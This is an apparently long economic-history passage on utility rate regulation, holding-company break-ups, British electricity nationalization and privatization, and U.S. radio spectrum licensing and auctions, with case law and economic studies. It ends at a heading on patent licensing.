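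### An exclusive territory in return for price control

Cities at first let electric companies compete. Forty-five still had the legal right to operate in Chicago in 1907. Insull thought this competition was wasteful, and on June 7, 1898, he told his industry that "acute competition necessarily frightens the investor" and makes capital expensive. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech* reprints his argument that one company should have exclusive control of each territory. In return, public officials would set prices based on cost plus a reasonable profit.

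Giberson writes in *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities* that Insull wanted regulation because he thought protection from competitors was worth giving up control of prices. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, adds that he faced calls for public ownership and corrupt city politicians. Once a company had built its wires, it could not move them to a friendlier city, so the council could threaten to withdraw its franchise. A state commission offered some protection from that threat.

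New York and Wisconsin put electric companies under state commissions in 1907, and about two-thirds of states had done so by 1920. A company usually had to connect any customer in its territory who would pay, keep enough capacity to meet demand, and get its prices approved. Many states also required companies to get permission before issuing securities or building large plants. The owners kept their title, control of management, and a regulated profit. States did not compensate them for losing control over prices, but the legal monopoly they received was very valuable.

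### How a commission sets prices

Commissions use the rate-of-return formula with an allowance for equipment that wears out:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (rate of return × undepreciated capital)

Take a utility that spent $1 billion on equipment expected to last 40 years. Each year it recovers one-fortieth of that sum, $25 million, as depreciation. After ten years, $750 million remains undepreciated. If operating costs are $200 million and the commission allows an 8% return, the company may collect:

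$200 million + $25 million + (8% × $750 million) = $285 million

If customers use 3 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 9.5 cents. The $25 million repays part of investors' original money, and the remaining $60 million pays interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. The company makes no profit on fuel and wages because it recovers only what it spends on them.

The return shrinks by $2 million a year as the equipment depreciates, so a company must keep investing to maintain its profit. This is fine when customers need the investment. But in 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a company may use too much capital if its allowed return exceeds what investors require, a result known as the **Averch–Johnson effect**.

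For example, suppose a neighborhood's demand is about to exceed its substation's capacity. The utility can build a new substation for $100 million or pay local factories $5 million a year to use less power at busy times. Investors require a 6% return, and the commission allows 8%.

| | New substation | Payments to factories |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay in the first year | $10.5 million | $5 million |
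| Customers pay over 40 years | $264 million | $200 million |
| Shareholders and lenders receive above their required return | $41 million | Nothing |

The substation costs customers $64 million more, but only the substation earns the company extra profit. Each year that profit equals (8% − 6%) × undepreciated capital. If the commission allowed exactly 6%, the company would have no such reason to prefer the substation, and if it allowed less, the company would have a reason to build too little.

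Commissions can refuse to let a company charge customers for wasteful projects, but they depend heavily on the company's own information. They set prices only occasionally, in proceedings called rate cases, which usually rely on a single year's costs. A company keeps any savings it makes between rate cases, so it has some incentive to economize.

Setting the rate of return is the hardest part. A utility's interest payments are easy to check, but nobody can directly observe the return its shareholders require. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) studies four decades of American electricity and gas rate cases. It compares the returns that commissions allowed shareholders with several financial estimates of what shareholders required, and finds a gap of one to five percentage points over the past three decades.

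Companies contributed to the gap by waiting longer to ask for new prices when their existing return was favorable. As a result, allowed returns rose quickly when capital became more expensive and fell slowly when it became cheaper. Commissions also tended to round returns to whole numbers, although a fraction of a percentage point can cost customers millions of dollars.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excess returns cost customers about $7 billion a year on average, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion depending on the benchmark. They also found evidence of the Averch–Johnson effect, in which a generous allowed return encourages utilities to build more than they need. In the 2026 version of *Rate of return regulation revisited*, one more percentage point of return on equity is associated with 2% to 4% more capital. But most of the $7 billion comes from customers paying too high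 a return on all capital, and relatively little from unnecessary building.

### The minimum owners must receive

The Constitution also limits how low a commission can set prices. In the railroad case *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court held that owners were entitled to a fair return on the value of their property. It told courts to assess that value using many kinds of evidence, including original construction cost, present construction cost, the market value of the company's stocks and bonds, and its probable earnings under the proposed prices. The Court also protected customers by barring a company from raising prices to pay returns on stock it had issued for more than its property was worth.

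This test was partly circular because a company's stock value depends on its expected profits, which depend on the prices the commission is about to set. Engineers also had expensive disputes over present construction cost. Regulators spent decades on valuations, as the railroad commission did when it tried to collect excess earnings.

The Court largely abandoned this approach in a dispute over natural gas, and the new rule came to govern electricity too. Hope Natural Gas, a West Virginia subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey, sold most of its gas to distributors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. In 1938 the cities of Cleveland and Akron complained that it charged too much. In 1942 the Federal Power Commission ordered Hope to cut its prices by about $3.6 million a year. The company and the commission disagreed about the value of Hope's property and the return it should earn on that property.

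| | Hope's position | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Value of property | $66 million | $33.7 million |
| Rate of return | At least 8% | 6.5% |
| Yearly return | At least $5.3 million | $2.2 million |

The commission had counted what Hope actually spent, less depreciation, but Hope wanted credit for what its system would cost to rebuild. The commission also refused to count about $17 million of old spending, most of which Hope had already charged to operating expenses, because counting it would make customers pay for it twice.

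In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the commission's price cut. It held that courts should judge a price order by its total effect, whatever method the commission used to reach it. An order is acceptable if the company can operate successfully, keep its finances sound, attract capital and compensate its investors for their risks, even if the return looks meager compared with the property's current value. The Court added that the Constitution required no more than this.

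Under *Hope*, investors are entitled to compensation for risk, but they have no right to set the price and no guarantee of a profit on every project. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the Court let Pennsylvania bar a utility from charging customers for about $35 million it had spent on nuclear plants that were later canceled, even though the spending was prudent at the time. Investors can therefore lose money on a failed project even though regulation would have capped their profit if it had succeeded.

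### Whether regulation lowered prices

In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland found little evidence for economists' long-held assumption that state commissions kept electricity cheap. They compared prices across states in the early 1920s, when about a third of states still had no commission regulating electricity, and adjusted for income, city population, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power. Prices in regulated states were less than 5% lower, and the difference was statistically weak. Stigler and Friedland suggested that customers and capital could move too easily for an electric company to have much monopoly power.

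Stigler and Friedland's paper helped turn economists against regulation, but its main estimate was wrong. The economist Sam Peltzman described the errors in an essay for Chicago Booth Review (1993). Stigler and Friedland had coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1, which made the estimated effect ten times too small. They also used common logarithms instead of natural ones, which shrank it by a further factor of about 2.3. When Peltzman corrected both mistakes using the original data, regulation appeared to have lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half.

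The corrected estimate is still statistically weak, so the true effect could be much smaller. The study also partly compared state regulation with city regulation, because cities in the "unregulated" states often controlled prices through their franchises. It therefore could not show what an uncontrolled monopoly would have charged.

Gregg Jarrell reported in 1978 that the states that regulated electric utilities early had begun with lower prices and profits than the others, and that both rose after regulation. This fits the theory that companies wanted state commissions to protect them from competition. Another theory is that commissions encouraged investment by giving companies secure prices, which protected them from opportunistic politicians. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*, discussing research through 2012, concludes that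 any such benefit to investment was apparently smaller than the harm from regulatory capture.

The evidence does not support a confident conclusion about whether commissions lowered prices. Jarrell's result casts serious doubt on the idea that early commissions served customers, while Peltzman's correction removes the best-known evidence that they made no difference. The more recent finding of excess returns does not settle the question, because a commission can allow too much profit and still hold prices below what an unregulated monopoly would charge.

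### Public systems and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Cities that owned their electric systems avoided having to set a private company's profit. The United States had roughly 3,000 municipal electric systems by the early 1920s, many of them in small towns. Rural customers later used federal loans to form cooperatives. Today private monopolies deliver about 70% of American electricity, and publicly or mutually owned utilities deliver the rest, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025).

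The federal government entered the electricity business on a large scale in 1933, when Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). This public corporation built dams for navigation, flood control and electricity, and sold power wholesale, giving preference to cities and cooperatives. Its first household rate was 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 kilowatt-hours each month and less after that, compared with a national average of about 5.5 cents. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power to serve as a "yardstick" for judging private prices.

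Private companies replied that the TVA's prices were an unfair yardstick, because the TVA had federal capital, paid no federal income tax, and could assign part of a dam's cost to flood control. These advantages make its prices poor evidence that public managers were more efficient, but customers still paid less, and private companies had to respond.

Eighteen power companies sued to stop the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). In *Tennessee Electric Power Co. v. TVA* (1939), the Supreme Court held that they could not challenge it, because their charters gave them no right to be free from competition. Later that year Tennessee Electric Power, the largest of their systems in the area, sold its electric properties for $78.6 million. The TVA bought the generators and long-distance lines, and cities and cooperatives bought most of the local networks.

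The owners agreed to this price, so the government did not have to condemn the property and prove just compensation in court. But the government could undercut them, and federal agencies had also been giving cities grants and loans to build competing networks. A company that refused to sell could have lost its customers, so the offer was hard to turn down.

### Breaking up the holding companies

State regulation had barely touched holding companies, which controlled other companies by owning their shares. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the private electric industry. Insull ran one of the largest groups.

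An operating company with $100 million of generators and wires might raise $80 million from bonds and non-voting shares and only $20 million from voting shares. A holding company can control it by buying just over half the voting shares for about $10 million. If the holding company raises that $10 million in the same proportions, only $2 million comes from its own voting shares, and a second holding company can control it for about $1 million. The second holding company's owners then control $100 million of property, although others supplied 99% of the money.

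The holding-company structure separated financial risk from control as thoroughly as any government had. It also weakened price regulation. Holding companies sold management and engineering services to the utilities they controlled, often at inflated prices. The utilities counted those fees as operating costs, so customers paid them through regulated rates. State commissions had little power over a parent company in another state.

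Insull's holding companies collapsed in 1932, and thousands of small investors lost their savings. Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised their securities and their dealings with their own utilities. Another provision, which the industry called the "death sentence," required the SEC to limit most groups to a single connected system and remove unnecessary layers of ownership.

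The Supreme Court upheld the forced break-ups in *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946). The Treasury did not pay shareholders for the loss of control, but they kept their investment in another form, usually shares in the separated companies or sale proceeds. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. In 2005, after regulators had gained other powers over the industry, Congress repealed the law, making it easier again for utilities in different regions to combine.

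### How Britain paid for nationalization

Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let local councils buy out private electric companies after 21 years, later extended to 42, for the depreciated value of their assets. *Seeking a Premier-League Economy* (Green and Haskel, 2004) describes the result as a patchwork of private and council systems too small to gain full economies of scale. In 1926 the government created a public board to build a national transmission grid, but left most power stations with their existing owners.

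The Labour government elected in 1945 went further. Under the Electricity Act 1947, the state bought the private companies and transferred the council systems to national ownership. Shareholders received government-guaranteed stock that paid 3% a year and matured between 1968 and 1973, as the British Electricity Authority told them in *Electricity Act 1947* (1948). An investor with shares valued at £1,000 got about £30 a year and gave up any claim on future profits. Retail prices roughly doubled over the next 20 years, so the fixed payments lost much of their value.

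The government based compensation on Stock Exchange prices, with a choice between a date before the 1945 election and one just before it announced the bill. In the debate recorded by Hansard, the Conservative Nigel Birch demanded an independent valuation of what a willing buyer would pay. He noted that only 45 of the 188 companies had a stock market price, so officials would have to invent prices for the rest. He also argued that the market price of a company facing nationalization mostly reflects guesses about compensation. Between the two dates, shares in one insurance company had risen 46% and those in a large bank 16%, while electricity shares had barely moved.

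Glenvil Hall replied for the government that almost nobody had expected Labour to win in 1945, so the first date gave a fair price. He added that a valuation based on future profits would have rewarded companies that had used local monopolies to pay high dividends, and that many companies held franchises that councils had the right to end, some already past their expiry date. His last point is a strong reason not to pay for indefinite future profits. Birch was right, though, that shareholders missed the general rise in share prices, and independent arbitrators could have taken the expiring franchises into account.

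The state issued a total of £342 million of stock to the former owners, according to Hansard (1966). For local councils, the government instead took over £195 million of outstanding electricity loans and paid £5 million for the disruption of separating electricity from their other services. It did not pay councils for the value of their systems beyond those debts, although they had built much of the industry.

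Public ownership did not give ministers a stable way to run the electricity industry. The law required managers to break even over time. Ministers were supposed to stay out of daily decisions, but Green and Haskel report that they often intervened. In 1967 the government told nationalized industries to base prices on the cost of additional output, but in the early 1970s it made many of them hold prices down to fight inflation, which caused heavy losses.

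### Who gained from privatization

Margaret Thatcher's government reorganized the industry in 1990 before selling most of it. The government split the Central Electricity Generating Board, which had produced and transmitted power in England and Wales, into three generating companies and a grid company. Twelve regional companies took over local distribution. The nuclear generating company stayed in public hands until 1996.

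In *The Restructuring and Privatisation of Britain's CEGB*, Newbery and Pollitt (1997) compared the privatised electricity industry with two projections of how the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board would have performed. Their central estimate was a permanent cost reduction of 5%, equal to an extra 40% return on assets. The savings came mainly from more efficient generation, a move away from nuclear power and lower emissions. The offsetting costs were more expensive French electricity, gas plants built too early, and the reorganization itself, which cost about £2.1 billion by 1996.

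Consumers and the government lost money, while producers gained more than the entire cost saving. In *The electricity supply industry*, Newbery and Pollitt (1997) calculated that about a quarter of the net gains went abroad. They thought more competition between generators would have lowered prices and shared the benefits better. Privatization could therefore benefit the country as a whole while leaving the public, the industry's former owners, worse off.

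The regional companies were natural monopolies, so Britain capped their prices. Unlike American rate-of-return regulation, a price cap sets the permitted price for several years and lets the company keep whatever it saves during that time. This removes much of the incentive to overbuild, but a cap set too high gives the company a large profit for little effort. The first caps let distribution charges rise by up to 2.5% a year above inflation. Profits rose sharply, and the regulator cut charges by 11% to 17% from 1995 and again the next year.

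*The Restructuring and Privatisation of the Electricity Distribution and Supply Businesses* (Domah and Pollitt, 2000) estimated the long-term results for these companies. The estimates depended on how quickly costs were assumed to have fallen under public ownership. The table uses the paper's 6% discount rate, which gives less weight to later gains.

| Yearly fall in costs under public ownership | Net gain from privatization | Consumers' share |
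|---|---|---|
| 0% | £13.7 billion | £14.8 billion |
| 1% | £7.3 billion | £8.4 billion |
| 2% (central case) | £2.1 billion | £3.3 billion |
| 3% | −£2.4 billion | −£1.3 billion |

Even in the central case, consumers did not begin to benefit until about 2000, a decade after the sale. Green and Haskel found that many state industries made their largest productivity gains before privatization, which suggests that reorganization and competition mattered more than ownership. The prospect of a sale may still have helped by forcing ministers to make unpopular changes.

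The government also kept a "golden share" in each regional company, which prevented takeovers. It gave up these shares in 1995, and American electric companies soon bought most of the regional companies. In 1997 a new Labour government imposed a one-time tax of £5.2 billion on the profits of privatized utilities, including £2.1 billion from electricity companies. The tax recovered part of investors' gains from the sale but left them in control.

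## Radio spectrum: public ownership and private licenses

Railroads and electric companies owned their property before governments regulated it. With radio, Congress acted before private ownership of frequencies was established. It declared in 1926 and 1927 that nobody could own a frequency, just as an Illinois judge was beginning to recognize private claims. Since then, private companies have used the radio spectrum under temporary federal licenses. The government gave all of these licenses away until 1994, and some became worth millions of dollars.

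### Why frequencies are scarce

A radio transmitter sends out waves at a particular frequency, which is the number of times they oscillate per second. A receiver picks out one station by tuning to its frequency. If two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency, or on frequencies too close together, listeners hear a jumble or a whistle. Broadcasting does not wear out a frequency, so the main value of holding a frequency is that everyone else must stay off it.

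Radio Broadcast (1926) counted 92 channels in the American broadcast band and estimated that foreign stations needed 14 of them, which left 78 for more than 500 American stations. Stations far apart could share a channel, but at night their signals could travel hundreds of miles and interfere with each other.

This shortage came partly from policy. Aitken (1994), in *Allocating the Spectrum*, distinguishes the physical limits of the spectrum from limits set by technology and by human institutions. Engineers kept making higher frequencies usable, and officials decided how many of those frequencies broadcasters could have.

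### Naval control and the founding of RCA

The Radio Act of 1912 required anyone who transmitted to get a license from the secretary of commerce. Congress had telegraph messages in mind, such as those between ships and shore. The licenses were free and gave nobody exclusive use of a frequency.

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, President Wilson put private stations under the Navy, which closed those it did not need. The Navy also bought many stations, whereas the government operated the railroads without buying them. After the war the Navy asked Congress for a permanent monopoly, but Congress refused, and the remaining commercial stations went back to their owners in 1920. The refusal had large consequences because, according to Rosen (1980) in *The Modern Stentors*, the Navy wanted to ban broadcasting as a frivolous use of the airwaves.

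The Navy had more success keeping foreigners out. In 1919 the British Marconi company was negotiating to buy powerful long-distance transmitters from General Electric, and naval officers asked General Electric's directors not to sell. According to an account in Radio Broadcast, the aim was to have radio channels "controlled entirely by American interests." General Electric bought British Marconi's stake in its American subsidiary and created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) to take over the subsidiary's business. The subsidiary's other shareholders received RCA stock, and RCA's charter limited foreign ownership to 20%.

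The government had changed who controlled the industry without seizing or buying anything. General Electric was free to refuse, although the Navy was an important customer. But RCA soon pooled its patents with those of General Electric, AT&T and Westinghouse, and Congress began to worry about an American radio monopoly instead.

### Two rulings that opened the airwaves

Regular broadcasting began in Pittsburgh in November 1920, and by the end of 1922 there were 576 stations. Universities, colleges and schools held 72 broadcasting licenses by January 1923 and newspapers held 69, according to Barnouw's *Tower in Babel*. Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, at first put broadcasters on a single frequency and made them share airtime. When the frequency filled up, he refused to issue more licenses.

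After a rejected applicant sued, a federal appeals court held in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923) that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover had to license anyone who met the requirements of the Radio Act of 1912. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* explains that he could still choose a station's frequency and hours. Hoover opened about 70 channels that year, and when those filled up, he processed new applications very slowly.

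Newcomers therefore bought existing stations, and Hoover's department let the license transfer with the equipment. The economist Thomas Hazlett describes this trade in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990). In 1926 AT&T sold a New York station to RCA for $1 million, of which $200,000 was for equipment. The other $800,000 was for a good frequency that AT&T had received free.

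In April 1926 a federal court took away Hoover's remaining power over radio stations. It held in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corp.* that he could not restrict their frequencies or hours, after Zenith's Chicago station had moved to a frequency he had not assigned to it. Hoover did not appeal, and in July the acting attorney general agreed with the court. By December about 75 new stations had gone on the air and a similar number had changed frequency, often drowning out other stations.

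### The Oak Leaves ruling

Some established stations turned to state courts for protection. The *Chicago Tribune* owned WGN, which broadcast at 990 kilohertz. When another Chicago station moved close to that frequency, the newspaper sued. The other station argued that a 40-kilohertz gap was enough and blamed any remaining interference on listeners' cheap receivers.

In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, decided in November 1926, Judge Francis Wilson ordered Oak Leaves, the newer station, to stay at least 50 kilohertz away from WGN. No statute gave WGN this protection. Wilson compared WGN's frequency to a trade name, which a business can come to own by making it familiar to customers. He held that WGN had acquired rights through its "outlay and expenditure of money and the investment of time," and that the earlier user had the better claim.

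Wilson's reasoning is the opposite of the Supreme Court's in *Munn v. Illinois*, where investing in a grain elevator gave its owners no right to control prices. Wilson treated the money WGN's owners had spent developing something valuable as a reason to let them exclude others from it. But he protected WGN only against a competitor, and did not decide whether the station also had rights against Congress.

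The ruling was also only a temporary order from a local trial court. Radio Broadcast welcomed it as an "acceptable precedent" but noted the court's limited jurisdiction. It also reported that a New York station had already hired a former mayor to bring a similar case. Congress acted before higher courts could settle the question.

### The Radio Act of 1927

On December 8, 1926, Congress passed a resolution, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, that limited broadcasting licenses to 90 days and required every applicant to sign away any right to a frequency based on earlier use. Historians disagree about how much the *Oak Leaves* ruling prompted the resolution. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) cites the economist Charlotte Twight's point that Congress was moving toward legislation months before the ruling. However, the waiver targeted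 exactly the kind of claim that Wilson had recognized.

President Calvin Coolidge signed the permanent law, the *United States Radio Act of 1927*, on February 23. It allowed private companies the "use" of radio channels "but not the ownership thereof." The table compares a license under the Act with the rights that *Oak Leaves* seemed to offer.

| | Right from first use | Federal license |
|---|---|---|
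| Basis | Money and time already invested | A finding that the license serves the public |
| Duration | No fixed end | Up to three years for broadcasters, renewable |
| Sale | Common in practice | Only with written federal consent |
| Protection from interference | Private lawsuits | Federal enforcement |
| Payment if the government ends it | Possible, but untested | None |

A new five-member Federal Radio Commission chose each station's frequency, power and hours. It could grant or renew a license if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase that Congress did not define. Commissioners could have no financial interest in radio, and at most three could belong to the same party. In 1934 Congress replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which inherited nearly all of these powers.

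Congress barred licenses for foreigners and for companies in which foreigners could vote more than a fifth of the stock. It also barred them for anyone whom a federal court had found guilty of monopolizing radio. Congress restricted joint ownership of radio and wire systems, a rule aimed at AT&T, whose patents the government would later open to competitors. Stations that gave time to one political candidate had to offer equal opportunities to the others, but the commission could not censor programs.

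The Act required the government to pay a station's owner just compensation only if the president took over the station in a war or other emergency. An owner who thought the offer too low could take 75% of it and sue for more. Congress therefore treated the transmitter as private property but denied that anyone could own the frequency, without which the transmitter was nearly useless.

### Who lost and who gained

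Congress did not compensate existing broadcasters for losing the chance to own their frequencies. Several went to court, with little success. When the Federal Radio Commission cut the hours of a station owned by New York City, the city argued that the order took its property. The court rejected this argument in *City of New York v. Federal Radio Commission* because broadcasting was interstate commerce, which Congress could regulate.

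In *White v. Johnson*, an appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether an established station's business, with its following of listeners and advertisers, was property under the Fifth Amendment. The justices dismissed the question without answering it. The owners of another Illinois station kept broadcasting after the commission refused to renew their license, and the courts ordered them to stop (*American Bond & Mortgage Co. v. United States*, 7th Cir. 1931).

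In *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Brothers* (1933), the Supreme Court upheld the commission's decision to shut down two Chicago stations so that one in Gary, Indiana, could use their frequency. The Court held that the owners had invested subject to Congress's power to regulate radio. This is close to the argument in *Munn*, but the result was harsher because the stations had to close, while a grain elevator could stay in business at a lower price. The general rule survives in *Acton v. United States*, where a later federal court held that the government owes compensation for vested property rights but not for licenses and permits, even valuable ones.

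Most large stations did very well under the commission, which largely restored Hoover's frequency assignments, enforced them, and kept new competitors out. It also refused to widen the broadcast band, although engineers knew how to use much higher frequencies. The official reason was that listeners would have to buy new radios. As Hazlett points out, they could have kept listening to the old stations on their old radios and bought new ones only if they wanted more stations.

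The losers were mostly small and nonprofit stations. The commission preferred applicants with good equipment, ample money and full schedules. It assigned many college stations to crowded channels with few broadcasting hours, and the number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. According to *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998), a trade journal suggested in 1928 that the surviving stations be charged a fee to compensate those that lost their licenses. Congress did not adopt the idea.

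Owners could still sell their licensed stations with the commission's approval, and the price included the value of the frequency. Private companies collected most of the value of spectrum that the public legally owned. Hazlett's 1990 article cites estimates that the free licenses of 492 television stations were worth about $17 billion in 1975, measured in 1985 dollars.

### Whether public ownership was necessary

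For decades, the Act's defenders usually argued that broadcasting would have been chaos without it. In 1943 Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Supreme Court that the spectrum was too small to accommodate everybody and that radio needed regulation just as cars needed traffic control.

The economist Ronald Coase attacked this reasoning in a 1959 article on the FCC. He argued that nearly every resource is scarce, and that most societies ration land and labor by price. A field cannot be used for wheat and parking at the same time, but nobody concludes that a commission must assign all fields. Coase attributed the chaos of 1926 to the lack of enforceable rights. He argued that the government could have defined those rights and sold them to the highest bidder. Leo Herzel, a law student, had published this idea in 1951.

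Coase thought owners could also settle most interference disputes by bargaining. Suppose a Chicago station could earn an extra $50,000 a year by raising its power, but would drown out a Milwaukee station's signal for part of its audience and cost it $20,000. If the Milwaukee station has a right to a clear signal, the Chicago station can offer it $30,000 to accept the interference, and both gain. If the damage would be $80,000, no deal is possible and the Chicago station doesn't raise its power. An official deciding the matter would have to estimate both figures, but each owner has good reason to know its own.

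Hazlett showed that lawmakers understood the problem quite well, contrary to Coase's view that they chose licensing because they misunderstood it. Witnesses had told Senate committees that stations were already buying and selling frequencies. Wallace White, the main sponsor in the House, said courts were bound to hold that earlier use created a prior right, and that this made legislation necessary. The broadcasters' association had itself proposed a public-interest test in 1925, when there was little interference. Hazlett concludes that the Act was a deal in which large broadcasters got protection from new competitors and politicians got influence over broadcasters.

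Hazlett's theory explains why the commission kept the band narrow. It explains the waiver less well, because after *Oak Leaves* large stations had a real prospect of permanent rights. Hoover complained that many of them were demanding private ownership of their channels. They received three-year licenses, which they would hardly have chosen if full ownership had been available.

Moss and Fein defend the lawmakers' motives, arguing that Congress cared less about interference than about a few companies controlling political speech. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, rivals could start new ones, but if it bought most of the powerful radio stations, the public would have no frequencies left. The ban on foreign owners supports this reading, since it removed potential buyers and did not help incumbents. Moss and Fein concede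 that the narrow band fits Hazlett's account better than theirs.

In a Senate exchange over what investors deserved, the Commerce Department's solicitor, Stephen Davis, defended license transfers because a station would otherwise be worth only scrap if its owner died or went bankrupt. Senator James Couzens of Michigan agreed that the investment deserved some protection. He did not object to an owner selling his equipment, but he thought the price should include nothing for the government's license. Congress accepted Couzens's principle that the frequency was public, but it did not stop owners from charging buyers for it.

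Congress could have addressed reasonable worries about concentrated power without public ownership, by selling permanent rights and limiting how many any company could hold. Licensing also did not prevent concentration. According to the Federal Judicial Center, NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85% of the country's nighttime broadcasting power at the end of 1938. The FCC used its licensing power against them in 1941, when it restricted the contracts that tied local stations to a network. The Supreme Court upheld the rules two years later, and NBC sold one of its two networks, which became ABC.

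Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, objects to Coase and Hazlett on technical grounds. The frequencies used in the 1920s behaved very differently from most used today, and the equipment was crude. Jackson concludes that property rights would have given cities more stations but rural areas much less service, leaving consumers worse off overall.

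For example, a powerful city station might reach a million farmers at night but earn little from them, because its advertisers are local shops. It would be willing to sell a distant competitor the right to interfere with its rural signal. Each farmer would get worse reception, but the farmers could not easily join together to outbid the competitor. Coase had acknowledged that bargaining could become practically impossible when very many people were involved.

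The trade in stations before 1926 shows that broadcasters could buy and sell frequencies once someone had defined them. But Hoover had defined them, and state courts probably could not have done the same one lawsuit at a time for signals that crossed several states. Some federal allocation was therefore probably necessary in the 1920s. Congress went further and had the government choose the broadcasters and review their programs every three years, though the government could have set the boundaries between frequencies without doing either.

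### Licensing speakers

When several applicants wanted the same frequency, the commission held a comparative hearing to decide which would serve the public best. The hearings were expensive, and the standards were vague enough to justify almost any result. In 1928 the commission said there was no room for "every school of thought" to have its own station. It preferred general-interest stations and expected them to carry a range of views, which in practice favored commercial broadcasters over unions, churches and political groups.

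The law forbade censorship, but a station owner who had to seek license renewal every few years had reason not to anger officials. In 1972, while *The Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Richard Nixon told aides that the newspaper's parent company would have trouble renewing its television licenses. People with ties to Nixon soon challenged the licenses of the company's two Florida stations. The challenges failed, but they cost the company legal fees and helped to drive down its share price.

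Licensing could also hold a station to account. Civil rights groups complained that WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, had suppressed the views of Black residents. The FCC renewed the license anyway, but in 1969 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to consider new applicants.

The Supreme Court decided the main free-speech case the same year. In 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired an attack by a conservative preacher on the journalist Fred Cook. Cook demanded free time to reply, and the FCC ordered the station to provide it under the agency's fairness doctrine, which required balanced coverage of public controversies. The station argued that the order violated the First Amendment.

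The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FCC in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*. It reasoned that if 100 people want licenses but only 10 frequencies exist, nobody can have a constitutional right to one, so the government may require the 10 who receive a license to let others be heard. Moss and Fein say the ruling supports their view that regulation protected speech from private monopoly.

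The journalist Fred Friendly reported in 1975 that Democratic officials had encouraged complaints like Cook's to harass right-wing stations. The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987 after concluding that it discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects.

*Red Lion* also depended on the scarcity of frequencies. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. The reasoning in *Red Lion* is therefore a doubtful basis for other controls on communication, including pre-release review of AI models, which do not interfere with one another as radio signals do.

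### From free licenses to auctions

The Federal Radio Commission suggested charging for licenses as early as 1929, and the House passed a bill to do so in 1932. Later presidents of both parties asked for similar powers, but Congress kept refusing. The FCC became known for delay. *Governing complex externalities* (Hazlett, Palida and Weiss, 2023) traces the idea of cellular telephones to research at Bell Labs during the Second World War, but the FCC did not issue most cellular licenses until 1984–89.

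Comparative hearings for more than 1,400 local cellular licenses would have taken years, so the FCC awarded most of the licenses by lottery. It required applicants to show that they could build and run a telephone system, and specialized firms began mass-producing the paperwork. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications. Hazlett estimates that people spent between $500 million and $1 billion trying to win licenses, and many winners then resold theirs.

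Congress finally authorized auctions in 1993, when it was looking for ways to reduce the deficit. It excluded broadcasting licenses and the renewal of existing licenses, so companies that had received frequencies for free could keep them on the same terms. The first auction began on July 25, 1994, and offered ten national paging licenses. Bidding on all ten was open at once, so a company outbid for one could switch to another, and the auction ended when nobody raised a bid on any license. After 47 rounds, the winning bids totaled $617 million.

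Later auctions were much larger. By 2023, winning bids since 1994 totaled more than $230 billion, without adjusting for inflation. Some of the early bids were never paid in full. In 1996 small companies bid about $10 billion for mobile licenses, mostly on government credit, and several went bankrupt. The FCC canceled the licenses of the largest, NextWave. Although the licenses conferred no ownership, the Supreme Court held in 2003 that bankruptcy law did not allow the FCC to cancel them merely because the company had not paid.

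Auctions clearly raised money and replaced a wasteful way of choosing licensees, but their wider benefits are harder to measure. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) estimates that auctions prevented about $17 billion in economic losses. This rule-of-thumb figure is about a third of the $52.6 billion collected through 2008, and it does not measure what customers gained.

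Changes in what a license allowed may have mattered more than how companies obtained it. In 1970 the FCC dictated a television station's service, technology, transmitter location and business model. From 1988 it let cellular companies replace the required analog system with digital ones, and later mobile licenses left most of these choices to their holders. Hazlett, Palida and Weiss compare the car telephones of 1946–78 with the cellular networks of 1983–2015 and find that companies with flexible licenses managed far more crowded and complicated networks. This is evidence against the old belief that only a central regulator could manage interference, but it cannot show how much the rules contributed, because better electronics explain much of the difference.

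Public ownership of the spectrum is still the law. The U.S. Code's *Waiver by License of Claims to Particular Frequency or of Electromagnetic Spectrum* requires applicants to give up any claim based on earlier use. But although the two Chicago stations had received nothing in 1933, the government chose to pay willing stations when it wanted television frequencies for mobile phones. In an auction that closed in 2017, phone companies and other buyers bid nearly $20 billion, and about $10 billion went to 175 television stations for giving up or changing their channels.

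## Patented inventions: licensing without the owner's consent

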